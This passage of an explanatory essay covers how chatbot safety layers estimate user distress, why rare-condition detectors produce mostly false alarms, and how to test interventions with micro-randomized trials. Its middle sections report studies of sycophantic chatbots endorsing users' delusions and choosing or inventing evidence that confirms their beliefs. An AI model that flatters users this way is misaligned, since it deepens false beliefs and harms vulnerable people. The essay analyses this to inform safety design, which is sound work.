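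More measurements can show how Ana and Ben differ. After a month, Ben may have written every night and Ana only during her night shifts. OpenAI's safety summaries also use information from over time, by carrying a note about earlier risk into a new chat. The chatbot can also ask who else they talk to when they can't sleep. This question is both an intervention and a measurement, since Ana and Ben would probably answer it differently. But if Ben invents a friend, his answer won't reveal his state.

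In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much an evaluator misses by seeing only the text. They collected answers from three leading chatbots to questions about health and money, then had a language model rate each answer's safety on a seven-point scale, with and without a profile of the person asking. For highly vulnerable people, such as someone with low income, heavy debt and no support, adding the profile lowered the same answers' rating from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe").

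Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users could close the gap by supplying the missing facts themselves. They added up to five facts to each question, choosing either those that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention or those that professionals considered most relevant to safety. Neither choice fully closed the gap. The size of the drop is uncertain because the researchers did not validate the judge against human ratings on a large scale, but its direction was the same for all three chatbots and both subjects.

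Real users' states are unknown, which makes it hard to test how well anyone infers them. Simulated users avoid this problem. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* used an AI instructed to play users with a set level of suicide risk, and clinicians judged the level from the conversations. The clinicians' 208 ratings matched the instructions 71.6% of the time, and 53 of the 59 mismatched ratings were below the instructed level. The simulated user may sometimes have failed to express the assigned risk, in which case the clinicians read the text correctly. But real people also understate their risk, and a safety layer that reads the same text would probably underestimate it too.

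### Two ways to estimate a hidden state

One reading of one message is noisy, so a designer needs a way to combine several. Exponential smoothing does this by mixing each new reading with the previous estimate. Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Companion*, describe a talking avatar for use in psychotherapy that works this way. A language model scores each statement from 0 to 1 on six emotions, such as anger and sadness. The system then updates its estimate for the session:

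new session state = 0.6 × current reading + 0.4 × old session state

Suppose the estimate for sadness is 0.2 and the client makes three statements that each score 0.6. The estimate rises to 0.44, then 0.54, then 0.57. If the next statement is a joke that scores 0, the estimate drops to 0.23, almost where it began. With these weights, the last three readings make up about 94% of the estimate.

A smaller weight on the current reading reduces noise but makes the estimate slower to respond. If the errors in successive readings are independent, a weight *a* multiplies their variance by *a*/(2 − *a*). With *a* = 0.6, the typical error shrinks by about a third. With *a* = 0.1, it shrinks by about three quarters, but the estimate takes seven messages to cover half the distance to a new level. Smoothing does not correct a consistent error, so if a client always sounds calmer than they are, the average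 will overstate their calm.

Mind Companion also keeps a slower, long-term estimate. When a session ends, the system sets this long-term state to 0.4 times the session state plus 0.6 times the old long-term state, and the next session starts from there. The analysis runs while the avatar is composing its reply, so a reading can influence only the reply after that. The system should not wait for an average to rise before responding to a suicidal statement, and Kamber and colleagues handle such statements separately. A classifier checks each statement for signs of a crisis, and if it finds any, the system ends the conversation, shows crisis numbers and blocks further use until a clinician has reviewed the case.

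Smoothing gives only the recent strength of a signal. Bayesian updating gives the probability that the user is in a particular state. It starts from how common the state is (the prior) and revises that figure according to how much more often a cue appears in people who are in the state than in people who are not.

Suppose 5% of users are dependent on a chatbot, and 60% of dependent users and 10% of others show a certain cue, such as saying that nobody else understands them. Among 1,000 users, 50 are dependent, and 30 of them show the cue. Of the other 950, 95 show it. A user who shows the cue therefore has a 30 in 125 chance of being dependent, or 24%.

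The calculation is shorter using odds. The prior odds are 1 to 19, and the cue is six times as common among dependent users as among others, so the odds become 6 to 19. A second, independent cue of the same strength makes them 36 to 19, which is a probability of 65%. A decision rule can weigh that probability against the downsides of acting. The absence of a cue is also evidence, since a user who does not show the first cue has only a 2.3% chance of being dependent.

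The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If 1% of users were dependent instead of 5%, two cues would give a probability of 27%. The calculation also assumes that the cues are independent of each other, both among dependent users and among everyone else, and they often aren't. Late-night messages and complaints about tiredness can both come from shift work. If the second cue always accompanied the first, it would add nothing and the probability would stay at 24%. A system that treats ten versions of the same complaint as ten separate cues will become almost certain without good reason.

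Real cues can also multiply the odds by much less than six. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, compared the donated chat histories of 766 people with their scores on the PHQ-8, a standard depression questionnaire. People with at least moderate symptoms had 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., against 9.7% for the rest. They also used more first-person pronouns and more absolute words. But the best classifier built on users' language flagged 49% of those with symptoms and about 32% of those without (calculated from the published figures). A flag therefore multiplies the odds of symptoms by only about 1.5, which would raise a 5% prior to about 7%.

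### False alarms when the condition is rare

Even a very good detector can produce mostly false alarms when the condition it looks for is rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.07% show signs of possible psychosis or mania. The shares of messages are smaller, at 0.05%, 0.03% and 0.01% respectively.

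If 1,500 of a million users (0.15%) have the condition, a detector with 90% sensitivity flags 1,350 of them and misses 150. With 99% specificity, it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. Only 1,350 of its 11,335 alarms, about 12%, are correct.

The same detector would do far better in a setting where the condition is more common.

| Setting | Share with the condition | Share of alarms that are true |
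|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users in a week, signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 6% |
| ChatGPT users in a week, signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 12% |
| Ash conversations, suicidal thoughts or self-harm, in a random sample by Stamatis and colleagues | 1.0% | 48% |
| Symptomatic users of a mental health chatbot, positive suicide-risk screen | 20.5% | 96% |

A company can't assume that an alarm will be as reliable in a general chatbot as in a clinic's app, because the share of alarms that are true depends on how common the risk is among users. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports that 87.5% of its filter's suicide alarms were true, with a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.8%. But roughly one in seven test items involved suicide. With the same error rates and OpenAI's prevalence figure of 0.15%, about 6% of the alarms would be true.

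Catching every case would barely raise the share of alarms that are true, because the false alarms come from the much larger group without the condition. In the example of a million users, perfect sensitivity would raise that share from 12% to 13%, while a specificity of 99.9% would raise it to 57%. A second check also helps by removing false alarms. If a reviewer had the same error rates as the detector and made independent mistakes, 92% of the alarms that passed both checks would be true, though the two together would catch only 81% of the real cases. In practice, the mistakes may not be independent, because an ambiguous message could cause both to err.

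OpenAI's figures are also sensitive to small detection errors. If a detector wrongly counted one user in 2,000, those errors would account for a third of a 0.15% estimate. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such numbers a lot. The figures count signs in conversations rather than users' mental states, so they leave out anyone who is suicidal but never mentions it to ChatGPT, and they may include people who were writing fiction.

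Missed cases are harder to count than false alarms, since nobody reviews a conversation that raised no alarm. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens* notes that the public does not know how often OpenAI's systems fail to alert parents when they should, or how long alerts take to arrive. To estimate the miss rate, a company has to review a random sample of all conversations, as the makers of Ash did.

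### How well classifiers do on real conversations

Clinicians reviewed 600 random Ash conversations without seeing the automatic results, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. A language model that screened the same conversations had flagged 11, including all six. This is a good result, but with so few cases, the model's true sensitivity could be as low as 54% (the lower end of the 95% confidence interval). If the model performed equally well at ChatGPT's prevalence of 0.15%, about 15% of its flags would be correct, compared with 6 in 11 here.

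The screening model sometimes gave different results for the same conversation. Stamatis and colleagues ran it four times on each conversation. In one batch, it flagged 576 of 10,000 conversations at least once, but 231 of those only once. They later required three flags out of four runs.

Human raters set the standard for these classifiers, and raters agree less when a judgement requires more inference. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, two reviewers agreed on whether a ChatGPT conversation concerned mental health in 94% of 370 conversations. Clinicians who looked for suicidal thoughts or self-harm in Ash conversations agreed 97% of the time.

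Raters agreed less in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which sorts messages using 28 categories. Their kappa was 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model agreed with the human majority almost as well, at 0.57, and was right about 78% of the time. Two of the researchers then checked every message the model had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They upheld 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts (85%) but only 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts (62%).

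Dependence is harder to identify because it shows in a pattern rather than a single remark. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled Replika and Character.AI chats donated by 110 adults. They defined 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance, such as letting the AI settle an emotional question or claiming that only the AI can meet one's needs. Median agreement was 0.73 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. Agreement was lowest, at 0.53, for compulsive return. Raters confirmed only one instance, and none of the automatic detectors found it. Transcripts rarely show that a user who returned had tried to stay away.

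Detectors for 12 of the 14 behaviours met the researchers' standard on test sets where one in five messages showed the behaviour. In the full set, however, only 16 of 12,726 user messages contained a claim that the AI was uniquely able to meet the person's needs. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the other messages would produce about 127 false alarms and at most 16 correct detections.

Even a correct detection does not establish that the user is worse off. Nguyen and colleagues found at least one of the behaviours in 63.2% of the conversations but visible harm linked to the AI in only 10.5%. The two most common behaviours were sharing details of one's private life and treating the AI as a real companion, and both are compatible with a good life. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend acting on recurring combinations of behaviours instead of single cues. This is consistent with Bayesian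 updating, in which several cues give stronger evidence than one as long as they don't repeat the same information.

A safety layer has a better chance of detecting distress a user is expressing now than of predicting who will later come to harm. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites a review of 17 machine-learning models that predict suicide. Most of the models separated high-risk from low-risk people well, but for most of them, no more than 1% of the people flagged went on to die by suicide. Established clinical questionnaires also do poorly, with as few as 5.5% of positive results proving correct in pooled studies.

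### Wellbeing scales as a check on behaviour

Psychologists have questionnaires for many of the states that a safety layer is meant to infer, and have tested them more thoroughly than any chatbot signal. A company could give a short questionnaire to a random sample of users, then test whether its chatbot signals move with the scores. Sehgal and colleagues did something close to this for depression, and the match was poor. Given one person with at least moderate symptoms and one with milder or no symptoms, their best classifier would rank the first higher only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ChatGPT also suggested professional help about equally often to both groups, in 16.9% of health conversations with people who had more symptoms and 16.0% of those with the rest.

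*Living with AI Companions* (2026) shows that such a scale can be as short as six questions. The researchers surveyed Character.AI users twice about life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower wellbeing, through reduced contact with other people. A company that counted only the time these users spent in the app could have recorded the same behaviour as success. Because this was a survey and not an experiment, some of the link may come from changes in people's lives that affected both their AI use and their wellbeing.

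A questionnaire for dependence is harder to choose. The young adults who told Milton and colleagues that they were dependent mostly scored on the "not dependent" side of existing scales. Perhaps those scales, which draw on research into addiction, miss the everyday kind of dependence in which someone can't start a project without asking a chatbot, or perhaps people use the word "dependent" loosely. Scores on several questions still rose with self-described dependence, so the scales may be more useful for tracking change than for deciding who is dependent.

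Even a good scale is imprecise for one person. The six wellbeing questions had an internal consistency of 0.88, a measure of how closely answers to the different questions move together. If that figure is also the scale's reliability, one user's score would have to change by about one standard deviation (the typical spread between people) before a designer could rule out measurement error with 95% confidence. Averaging over a thousand users makes that error about thirty times smaller. The PHQ-8 covers the past two weeks, so it can't show whether tonight's reply helped. Wellbeing scales therefore suit the slow loop, which can use averages collected over time, while the fast loop has to rely on the user's words and on asking how they are.

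## How a user and a chatbot reinforce each other

A chatbot's replies can change the user's state, which the safety layer estimates. Suppose a user hints that colleagues are plotting against them, and the chatbot agrees that this sounds suspicious. The user may write the next message with more conviction, which gives the chatbot a stronger claim to agree with.

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, compare this reinforcement to a psychiatric phenomenon in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. They point to chatbots' sycophancy, which training on human ratings can produce, and to how chatbots adapt their replies to everything earlier in the conversation. Users, in turn, tend to prefer information that supports what they already believe, and a fluent, confident reply can seem like an independent opinion. The effect should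 be strongest in people who form firm beliefs on little evidence, as some people with psychosis do, and in people who have few others to check their ideas with. Social media feeds can also reinforce beliefs, but *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) argues that the influence there runs mostly from the feed to the user, while a chatbot's user changes its output with every message.

Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea in about 300 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini. One copy played a user with a set level of paranoia who discussed a worrying event at work for ten turns. The other played a chatbot with one of six conversational styles, which ranged from feeding the paranoia to asking questions. More paranoia on either side led to more on the other. Since neither side was a person, this is evidence about how one model responds to paranoid text. Dohnány and colleagues also call many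 parts of their account speculative.

### When the loop grows and when it dies out

Two lines of arithmetic show why a small difference in agreeableness can matter so much:

conviction next turn = 0.7 × conviction now + 0.5 × the chatbot's endorsement

endorsement = *k* × conviction now

The 0.7 means a user who got no endorsement would lose 30% of their conviction each turn. The 0.5 is the weight the user gives to the chatbot's endorsement, and *k* is how strongly the chatbot endorses what the user believes. These numbers are only for illustration. Substituting the second line into the first shows that next turn's conviction is (0.7 + 0.5*k*) times the current conviction.

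The figure in brackets is the loop gain, the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks in one trip around the loop. With *k* = 0.5 the gain is 0.95, so conviction shrinks by 5% a turn and about a third of it is left after 20 turns. With *k* = 0.8 the gain is 1.10, so conviction grows by 10% a turn and is almost seven times as high after 20. The loop is stable, meaning disturbances die out, when *k* is below 0.6. Single replies might look almost the same on either side of that threshold.

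The same arithmetic can help a designer decide where to weaken the loop. Starting from *k* = 0.8, stability returns if *k* falls below 0.6, if the user's weight on the chatbot falls from 0.5 to below 0.375, or if the carry-over falls from 0.7 to below 0.6. The designer directly controls only *k*. A warning about sycophancy might reduce the weight, and a conversation with a sceptical friend might reduce the carry-over, but both depend on the user.

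An intervention that lowers conviction without changing the gain has only a temporary effect. If one reply halves the user's conviction and the chatbot then goes back to *k* = 0.8, conviction returns to its earlier level in about seven turns. A safety layer therefore has to change how the chatbot replies for the rest of the conversation.

Getting just below the tipping point is not enough either, because a stable loop can still leave the user far more convinced. Suppose that troubles outside the chat add one point of conviction every turn. With *k* = 0.5, conviction levels off at 20 points, about six times the 3.3 points it reaches with *k* = 0.

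Real conviction cannot grow forever, and more elaborate models let it level off. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), the gain is the product of how much the assistant echoes the user and how much the user likes flattery. Above a critical value, the belief sustains itself, and the user then needs a larger push to return to an objective view. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) summarizes a model by Gallacher in which the chatbot's sycophancy responds to the user's satisfaction. In the two-line version, *k* would then rise during the conversation, and a loop that began as stable could become unstable. None of these models includes an estimate of the gain for real users, and the two-line version also ignores delays, which cause other problems.

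### What 19 people's chat logs show

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) estimated these influences from real conversations. Nineteen people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots donated 390,447 messages. Most came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. At least ten of the 19 had mainly used GPT-4o.

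A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion, using a method similar to the one used for the 28 message categories described earlier. By this measure, 28.6% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion, almost twice the 15.3% of users' messages that did.

Mehta and colleagues then fitted a statistical model with four pathways: user to chatbot, chatbot to user, and each party to its own later messages. In this model, every delusional message adds to a running total of influence along a pathway, and the total decays with each turn of whoever is being influenced. The half-life is the number of turns it takes for half of the influence to disappear. The strength determines how far the remaining influence raises the log-odds of another delusional message. (Adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds.)

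To test whether the influence runs both ways, the researchers removed the chatbot-to-user pathway from the model and fitted it again. This one-way version, in which the chatbot echoes its user's delusions without affecting the user, fitted much worse. The likelihood-ratio statistic was 2,988, and it would have been around 3 if the removed pathway had contributed nothing.

The estimates differ greatly between pathways. The two columns of odds below follow from the fitted values for an average participant.

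| Influence | Strength | Half-life in turns | Odds of delusion in the next message | Odds two turns after that | Average influence over the logs (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.5 | × 1.1 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 | × 1.1 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 | × 1.5 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 | × 1.7 | 1.09 |

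A user's delusional message has a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. If the conversation has been free of delusion so far, the message raises the chance that the chatbot's next message endorses a delusion from about 7% to 21%, and this effect has almost disappeared two turns later. The chatbot's effect on the user starts smaller but fades more slowly, so it is the larger of the two after about two turns.

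Over a whole conversation, though, the largest influence is that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. In about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, this influence had multiplied the odds of delusion by more than seven. The other pathways reached that level in at most 3% of messages. The chatbot's influence on itself is the largest partly because it lasts and partly because the chatbots produced so many delusional messages. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, a heavy wheel that keeps turning after a push.

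If the chatbot's endorsement in the two-line model also includes 0.3 times its own previous endorsement, *k* = 0.5 is no longer safe. Conviction eventually grows by 5% a turn instead of shrinking by 5%. This changes which part of the loop to interrupt, because a chatbot that stops mirroring the user can still sustain the spiral by building on what it has already written.

Mehta and colleagues therefore want evaluators to test both whether a chatbot avoids writing something harmful and whether it can recover after it does. Removing the chatbot's earlier endorsements from its context might help it recover. Grow Therapy did something similar when it gave its coach less of the past conversation, and Allan Brooks got out of his delusion with help from Gemini, which didn't have thousands of earlier messages to stay consistent with. But the statistical model assumes that influence resets to zero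 with each new conversation, so it provides no evidence on how much a fresh start helps.

The study's main result may not apply to other users, because the participants had severe episodes and chose to donate their logs to research on chatbot harm. The result also relies on imperfect labels. Human raters agreed with the labelling model on about 75% of the chatbot messages and 67% of the user messages that it marked as delusional.

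The bigger problem is that the model measures whether earlier messages predict later ones, which doesn't prove that they cause them. Suppose a user hints at a delusion and the labelling model misses it. The chatbot endorses the idea openly, and then the user does too. The chatbot's message would predict the user's even if it had no effect, because it reflected what the user already believed. Similarly, when a conversation stays on one subject, the chatbot can appear to be influencing itself. An experiment could separate these explanations, but trying to induce delusions in people would be unethical.

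### Why careful reasoning is not enough

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to test whether the loop affects only people who reason badly. The simulated user follows Bayesian updating perfectly and has no wish to be proved right.

Take their example of a user who wonders whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation they are, and the user starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

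1. The user states an opinion, choosing "safe" or "dangerous" with probabilities that match their current belief.
2. The bot looks at two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the other way.
3. The bot reports one piece. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it correctly. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion the user just stated, and makes it up if necessary.
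4. The user updates their belief, assuming that the reply was impartial.

Each reply shifts the user's odds by a factor of 1.5 toward one belief or the other, so a user who starts at 50% passes 99% once one side leads by twelve replies. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure that vaccines were dangerous. This almost never happened with an impartial bot, but it happened half the time with a bot that was always sycophantic, because its replies contained no real evidence and chance decided which belief took hold. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, there was significantly more false certainty than with none.

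This model has a tipping point as well. A user who is nearly sure that vaccines are dangerous will say so almost every round. An impartial reply supports that belief 40% of the time, and a sycophantic one always does. Once more than one reply in six is sycophantic, most replies support the false belief and it tends to grow.

Chandra and colleagues also included a bot that made false claims at random, regardless of what the user had said. It caused false certainty less often than the sycophantic bot at every level tested. Both bots made false claims, but only the sycophantic one based them on what the user said, so the feedback does harm beyond that of the false claims themselves.

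Chandra and colleagues next had the sycophantic bot report only true evidence. This helped but did not solve the problem, because the bot could still choose which true evidence to report. At least one of the two pieces of evidence points the wrong way in 64% of rounds, which is often enough to sustain a false belief if the bot always picks it. By the same calculation as before, the tipping point moves from 17% sycophantic replies to about 42%. That is a large improvement, but 42% is still below the 50–70% that they cite as a 2025 estimate for leading models of the time.

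The other remedy was to warn the user. The warned user knows how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies and estimates how sycophantic this one is while learning about vaccines. False certainty became much rarer, but when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, it was still significantly more common than with an impartial bot. Above 50%, the flattery was so obvious that the user learned to ignore it. When Chandra and colleagues combined the two remedies, the truthful bot misled the warned user more often than the lying one, probably because selected facts are harder to recognize as flattery.

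This result depends mostly on the fourth step, where the user treats each reply as independent evidence. An unwarned user never questions that independence, even after 50 replies that all agree with them. "Ideal" therefore describes only how the user calculates, since their understanding of the bot is badly wrong. Once that understanding is right, Bayesian updating itself limits the damage. Averaged over all the levels of sycophancy that a warned user thinks possible, they can reach 99% certainty in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99. The warning helps much more than the paper's title might suggest, although a rate of even 0.1% among a billion users would affect a million people.

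Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, isolate the same premise and test its effect on real people. They prove that if a bot always draws its examples from whatever the user currently believes, the average belief across many users does not change, but each user becomes more confident.

In one experiment, 557 people tried to guess the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants gave their best guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then gave them another sequence for the next round. A person who guessed "goes up by two" might see 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which does not.

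| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People did about as badly with the unmodified chatbot as with the one instructed to confirm their guesses. The unmodified chatbot did not need to lie, because its sequences fitted the true rule. In this respect it resembled the truthful sycophant in the simulation, but with real people as users. People also did better with random examples than with examples chosen to contradict them. That suggests a safety layer might do more good by introducing evidence that does not depend on the user's view than by arguing against that view. However, the task took about five minutes and nobody had a stake in the answer. People may hold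 on to beliefs about their health or family much more tightly.

### Feeding a risk score back to the chatbot

Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, tried to weaken the loop during conversations. They built simulated users from the posts of Reddit users. One group had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices or feeling unreal. A matched comparison group posted about subjects like cooking and engineering. A language model imitated each person based on five of their posts and chatted for 34 turns with GPT-5 or a small version of Llama or Qwen.

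A classifier scored every message from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembled posts from the first set of forums. For simulated users from those forums, the score rose by about 0.02 a turn with all three chatbots, while it fell slightly for the comparison group. The score rose fastest when users and chatbots discussed whether reality is fake or a simulation. The chatbots often remarked in these discussions on how hard it is to prove what is real.

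Shimgekar and colleagues then added the score of the user's latest message to the chatbot's instructions at each turn, with a request to respond "accordingly". The trend reversed, and the score fell by 0.017 to 0.019 a turn. In one conversation without the score, a simulated user believed a website's moderators were targeting them. The chatbot called this alarming and asked what other patterns they had noticed. Chatbots given the score tended to avoid encouraging such beliefs and to ask neutral questions.

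Including the score in the chatbot's prompt creates a fast closed loop that needs no retraining. But the instructions didn't set a target or explain what the score meant, so the chatbot had to work out its own rule for using it. The study compared only prompts with and without the score. A fixed instruction to be careful with unusual beliefs might have worked equally well, and it would be an open-loop fix because it doesn't depend on the score.

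It is also unclear what the score measures. Some of the forums were about depersonalization, a sense of being unreal that people usually recognize as a feeling rather than a fact. A chatbot could also lower the score by changing the subject, even if the user's beliefs stayed the same. Human annotators who read 100 of the conversations mostly agreed with the study about whether delusional language had decreased, so classifier error alone does not explain the effect. But as in the experiment by Dohnány and colleagues, the user was a language model, which may follow a change of tone more quickly than a frightened person would.

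### The dispute over cause

Some psychologists doubt that this is a new cause of illness. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, argue that people with psychosis have always worked the media of their day into their delusions. Patients once believed that the radio or television was sending them messages. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* describes more recent patients who felt that social media platforms or their phones were reading their thoughts. A chatbot might likewise supply the content of a delusion that would have developed anyway.

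The best evidence on how often chatbots play a larger role comes from patient records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, summarized in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Of 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, the researchers classified 28 as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. Another 28 had delusions about AI but showed no sign of having used a chatbot, as Carlbring and Andersson would predict. Among the 28 chatbot users, the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of cases, was the object of the delusion in 21%, and rarely set off new symptoms.

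Those numbers are small, come from one hospital and rest on a rating system that nobody has validated clinically. They also depend on whether clinicians thought to ask about chatbots. Twenty-four of the 28 cases appeared after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. The researchers connect this with that model's sycophancy, but the period after its release covers more than half of the study, and many more people were using chatbots by then.

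Still, under the two-line model, we would expect a chatbot to worsen some people's psychotic symptoms without causing them. If conviction starts at zero, it stays at zero for any value of *k*, because the loop can only amplify existing conviction. For a person in a first episode, as 61% of the 28 were, the difference between a passing suspicion and a fixed belief may matter a great deal.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* considers it equally plausible that already vulnerable people turn to chatbots more and that heavy use then makes their condition worse. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) respond to the comparison with radio by arguing that a chatbot may help build a delusion, because it answers endlessly, in the user's own language, with material made for that user. They offer this as a framework for research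 to test. Batista and Griffiths have shown such an effect for guesses about numbers, and the chat logs are consistent with one for delusions, but neither study shows how many of the people who became ill would have stayed well without a chatbot.

The two camps disagree less about what a chatbot should do. Carlbring and Andersson accept that interactivity increases the risk, because a book or a film cannot respond. They want chatbots to detect signs of delusion and change their tone, which means lowering *k* in the two-line model. The chatbot would acknowledge the person's fear without endorsing the belief behind it.

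## Finding out whether an intervention helps

Suppose a company has its chatbot change tone or check in when a user seems to be in trouble. Using logs to compare users who got this intervention with users who did not can give the wrong answer about whether it helps, because a safety layer intervenes mostly with people who are already at risk.

### How a helpful check-in can look harmful

In this invented example, a safety layer checks in with 1,000 of 2,000 users, and a survey the next day asks everyone whether they are distressed.

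| Users | Got a check-in | Of these, distressed next day | Got no check-in | Of these, distressed next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 800 | 320 (40%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| Low risk | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 330 (33%) | 1,000 | 180 (18%) |

The check-in helps both high-risk and low-risk users, but in the bottom row it appears to nearly double distress because most of the people who got one were at high risk to begin with. Statisticians call this confounding, since risk affects both who gets the check-in and how they feel the next day.

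A company that knew everyone's risk could compare users at the same risk who did and didn't get a check-in. In this example, 22.5% of users would be distressed if everyone got a check-in and 30% if nobody did. But the layer only estimates risk, and it may miss differences within the high-risk group that also affect who gets a check-in.

Comparing each person with themselves on different days removes the effect of fixed differences between people, such as personality, but not of factors that change from day to day. *Realizing the potential of mobile interventions for education*, for example, cites research in which students tended to be more keyed up before they started using other media while studying. Being keyed up may lead them to switch, or they may be keyed up because they already intend to switch.

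### Randomizing each decision

Health researchers faced this problem with just-in-time adaptive interventions, which use phones and wearables to estimate when someone needs support and to adapt that support to the person's state or surroundings. An app might suggest a walk when the weather is good and its user has been sitting all morning. A chatbot that checks in at signs of distress would also count.

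Klasnja and colleagues proposed the micro-randomized trial in 2015 as a way to test such interventions. An ordinary randomized trial assigns each person once, to receive a treatment or not. A micro-randomized trial assigns the same person again and again, as Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021), in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, explain:

1. The researchers choose decision points, the moments when an intervention might be useful. A person may have hundreds of them.
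2. At each decision point, the system checks whether acting would be appropriate. An exercise app should not send a suggestion to someone who is driving, for example.
3. If acting is appropriate, the system acts with a known probability, such as 60%, and otherwise does nothing.
4. The system records an outcome soon afterwards, such as the number of steps in the next half hour.
5. The researchers compare the outcomes after action with those after inaction, averaged over people, times and circumstances.

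Because the system decides at random whether to act, people should on average be in the same condition when it acts as when it does not. The system can be more likely to act at risky moments, as long as it records the probability it used. Suppose the layer in the table had picked users at random, with an 80% chance of a check-in for those it rated high-risk and 20% for the rest. An analyst can correct for the unequal chances by weighting each user by one divided by their chance of ending up in the group they did. Each low-risk user who got a check-in then counts as five people, and each high-risk user who got one counts as 1.25. With these weights, 22.5% of the check-in group and 30% of the other group are distressed, which is correct. The weighted figures would be correct even if the layer rated risk poorly, because only the rating and chance determined who got a check-in.

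The effect at decision point *t* is

*β*(*t*) = E[ *Y*(past, 1) − *Y*(past, 0) | *I*(*t*) = 1 ]

Here *Y*(past, 1) is the outcome soon after *t* if the system acts at that point, and *Y*(past, 0) is the outcome if it does not. "Past" stands for whatever the system did earlier, and *I*(*t*) = 1 means that the person is eligible, i.e. that acting is appropriate at *t*. E is the average over people and everything that has happened to them so far. So *β*(*t*) is the average difference that acting at *t* makes among eligible people. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person at the same moment, but randomization lets researchers estimate the average difference. To get a single figure for the whole trial, they average *β*(*t*) over all decision points, giving more weight to those at which more people were eligible.

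Qian and colleagues call this a causal excursion effect because it measures a brief departure from the trial's usual schedule. The effect therefore depends on that schedule. One more check-in may help someone who gets one every other day but do nothing for someone who gets four a day and has stopped reading them. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) extends the method to yes-or-no outcomes, which would suit measuring whether a user called a helpline.

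### HeartSteps and the fading of prompts

HeartSteps is an app that encourages inactive adults to walk. In its first micro-randomized trial, 37 people used it for six weeks and wore a wristband that counted their steps. Each person had five decision points a day, at times they chose, for a total of 210. At each one, the app had a 60% chance of sending a suggestion. Half of the suggestions were for a walk of two to five minutes and half for a brief movement such as stretching.

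The researchers first planned to send about two suggestions a day. In pilot testing, people missed about one a day because their phones were in a bag or coat pocket, so the researchers raised the average to three. They measured steps over the 30 minutes after each suggestion because people might need more than 15 minutes to act on it, while a full hour would include too much unrelated walking.

On average, a suggestion increased steps in the next half hour by about 14%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1% to +31%. The effect fell from about 66% on the first day to 16% halfway through the trial, and the fitted line reaches zero after about four weeks. The evidence for this decline is stronger than for the average effect. A one-week test would have made the suggestions look much more useful than they were over six weeks.

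In the second version, HeartSteps V2, a learning algorithm chose when to send walking suggestions. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes how the algorithm updated two estimates every night: how much a suggestion would increase steps in the person's current circumstances, and how much it would reduce the benefit of later suggestions, based on a running count of recent ones. The algorithm was more likely to send a suggestion when it calculated a higher probability that the immediate benefit exceeded the later loss.

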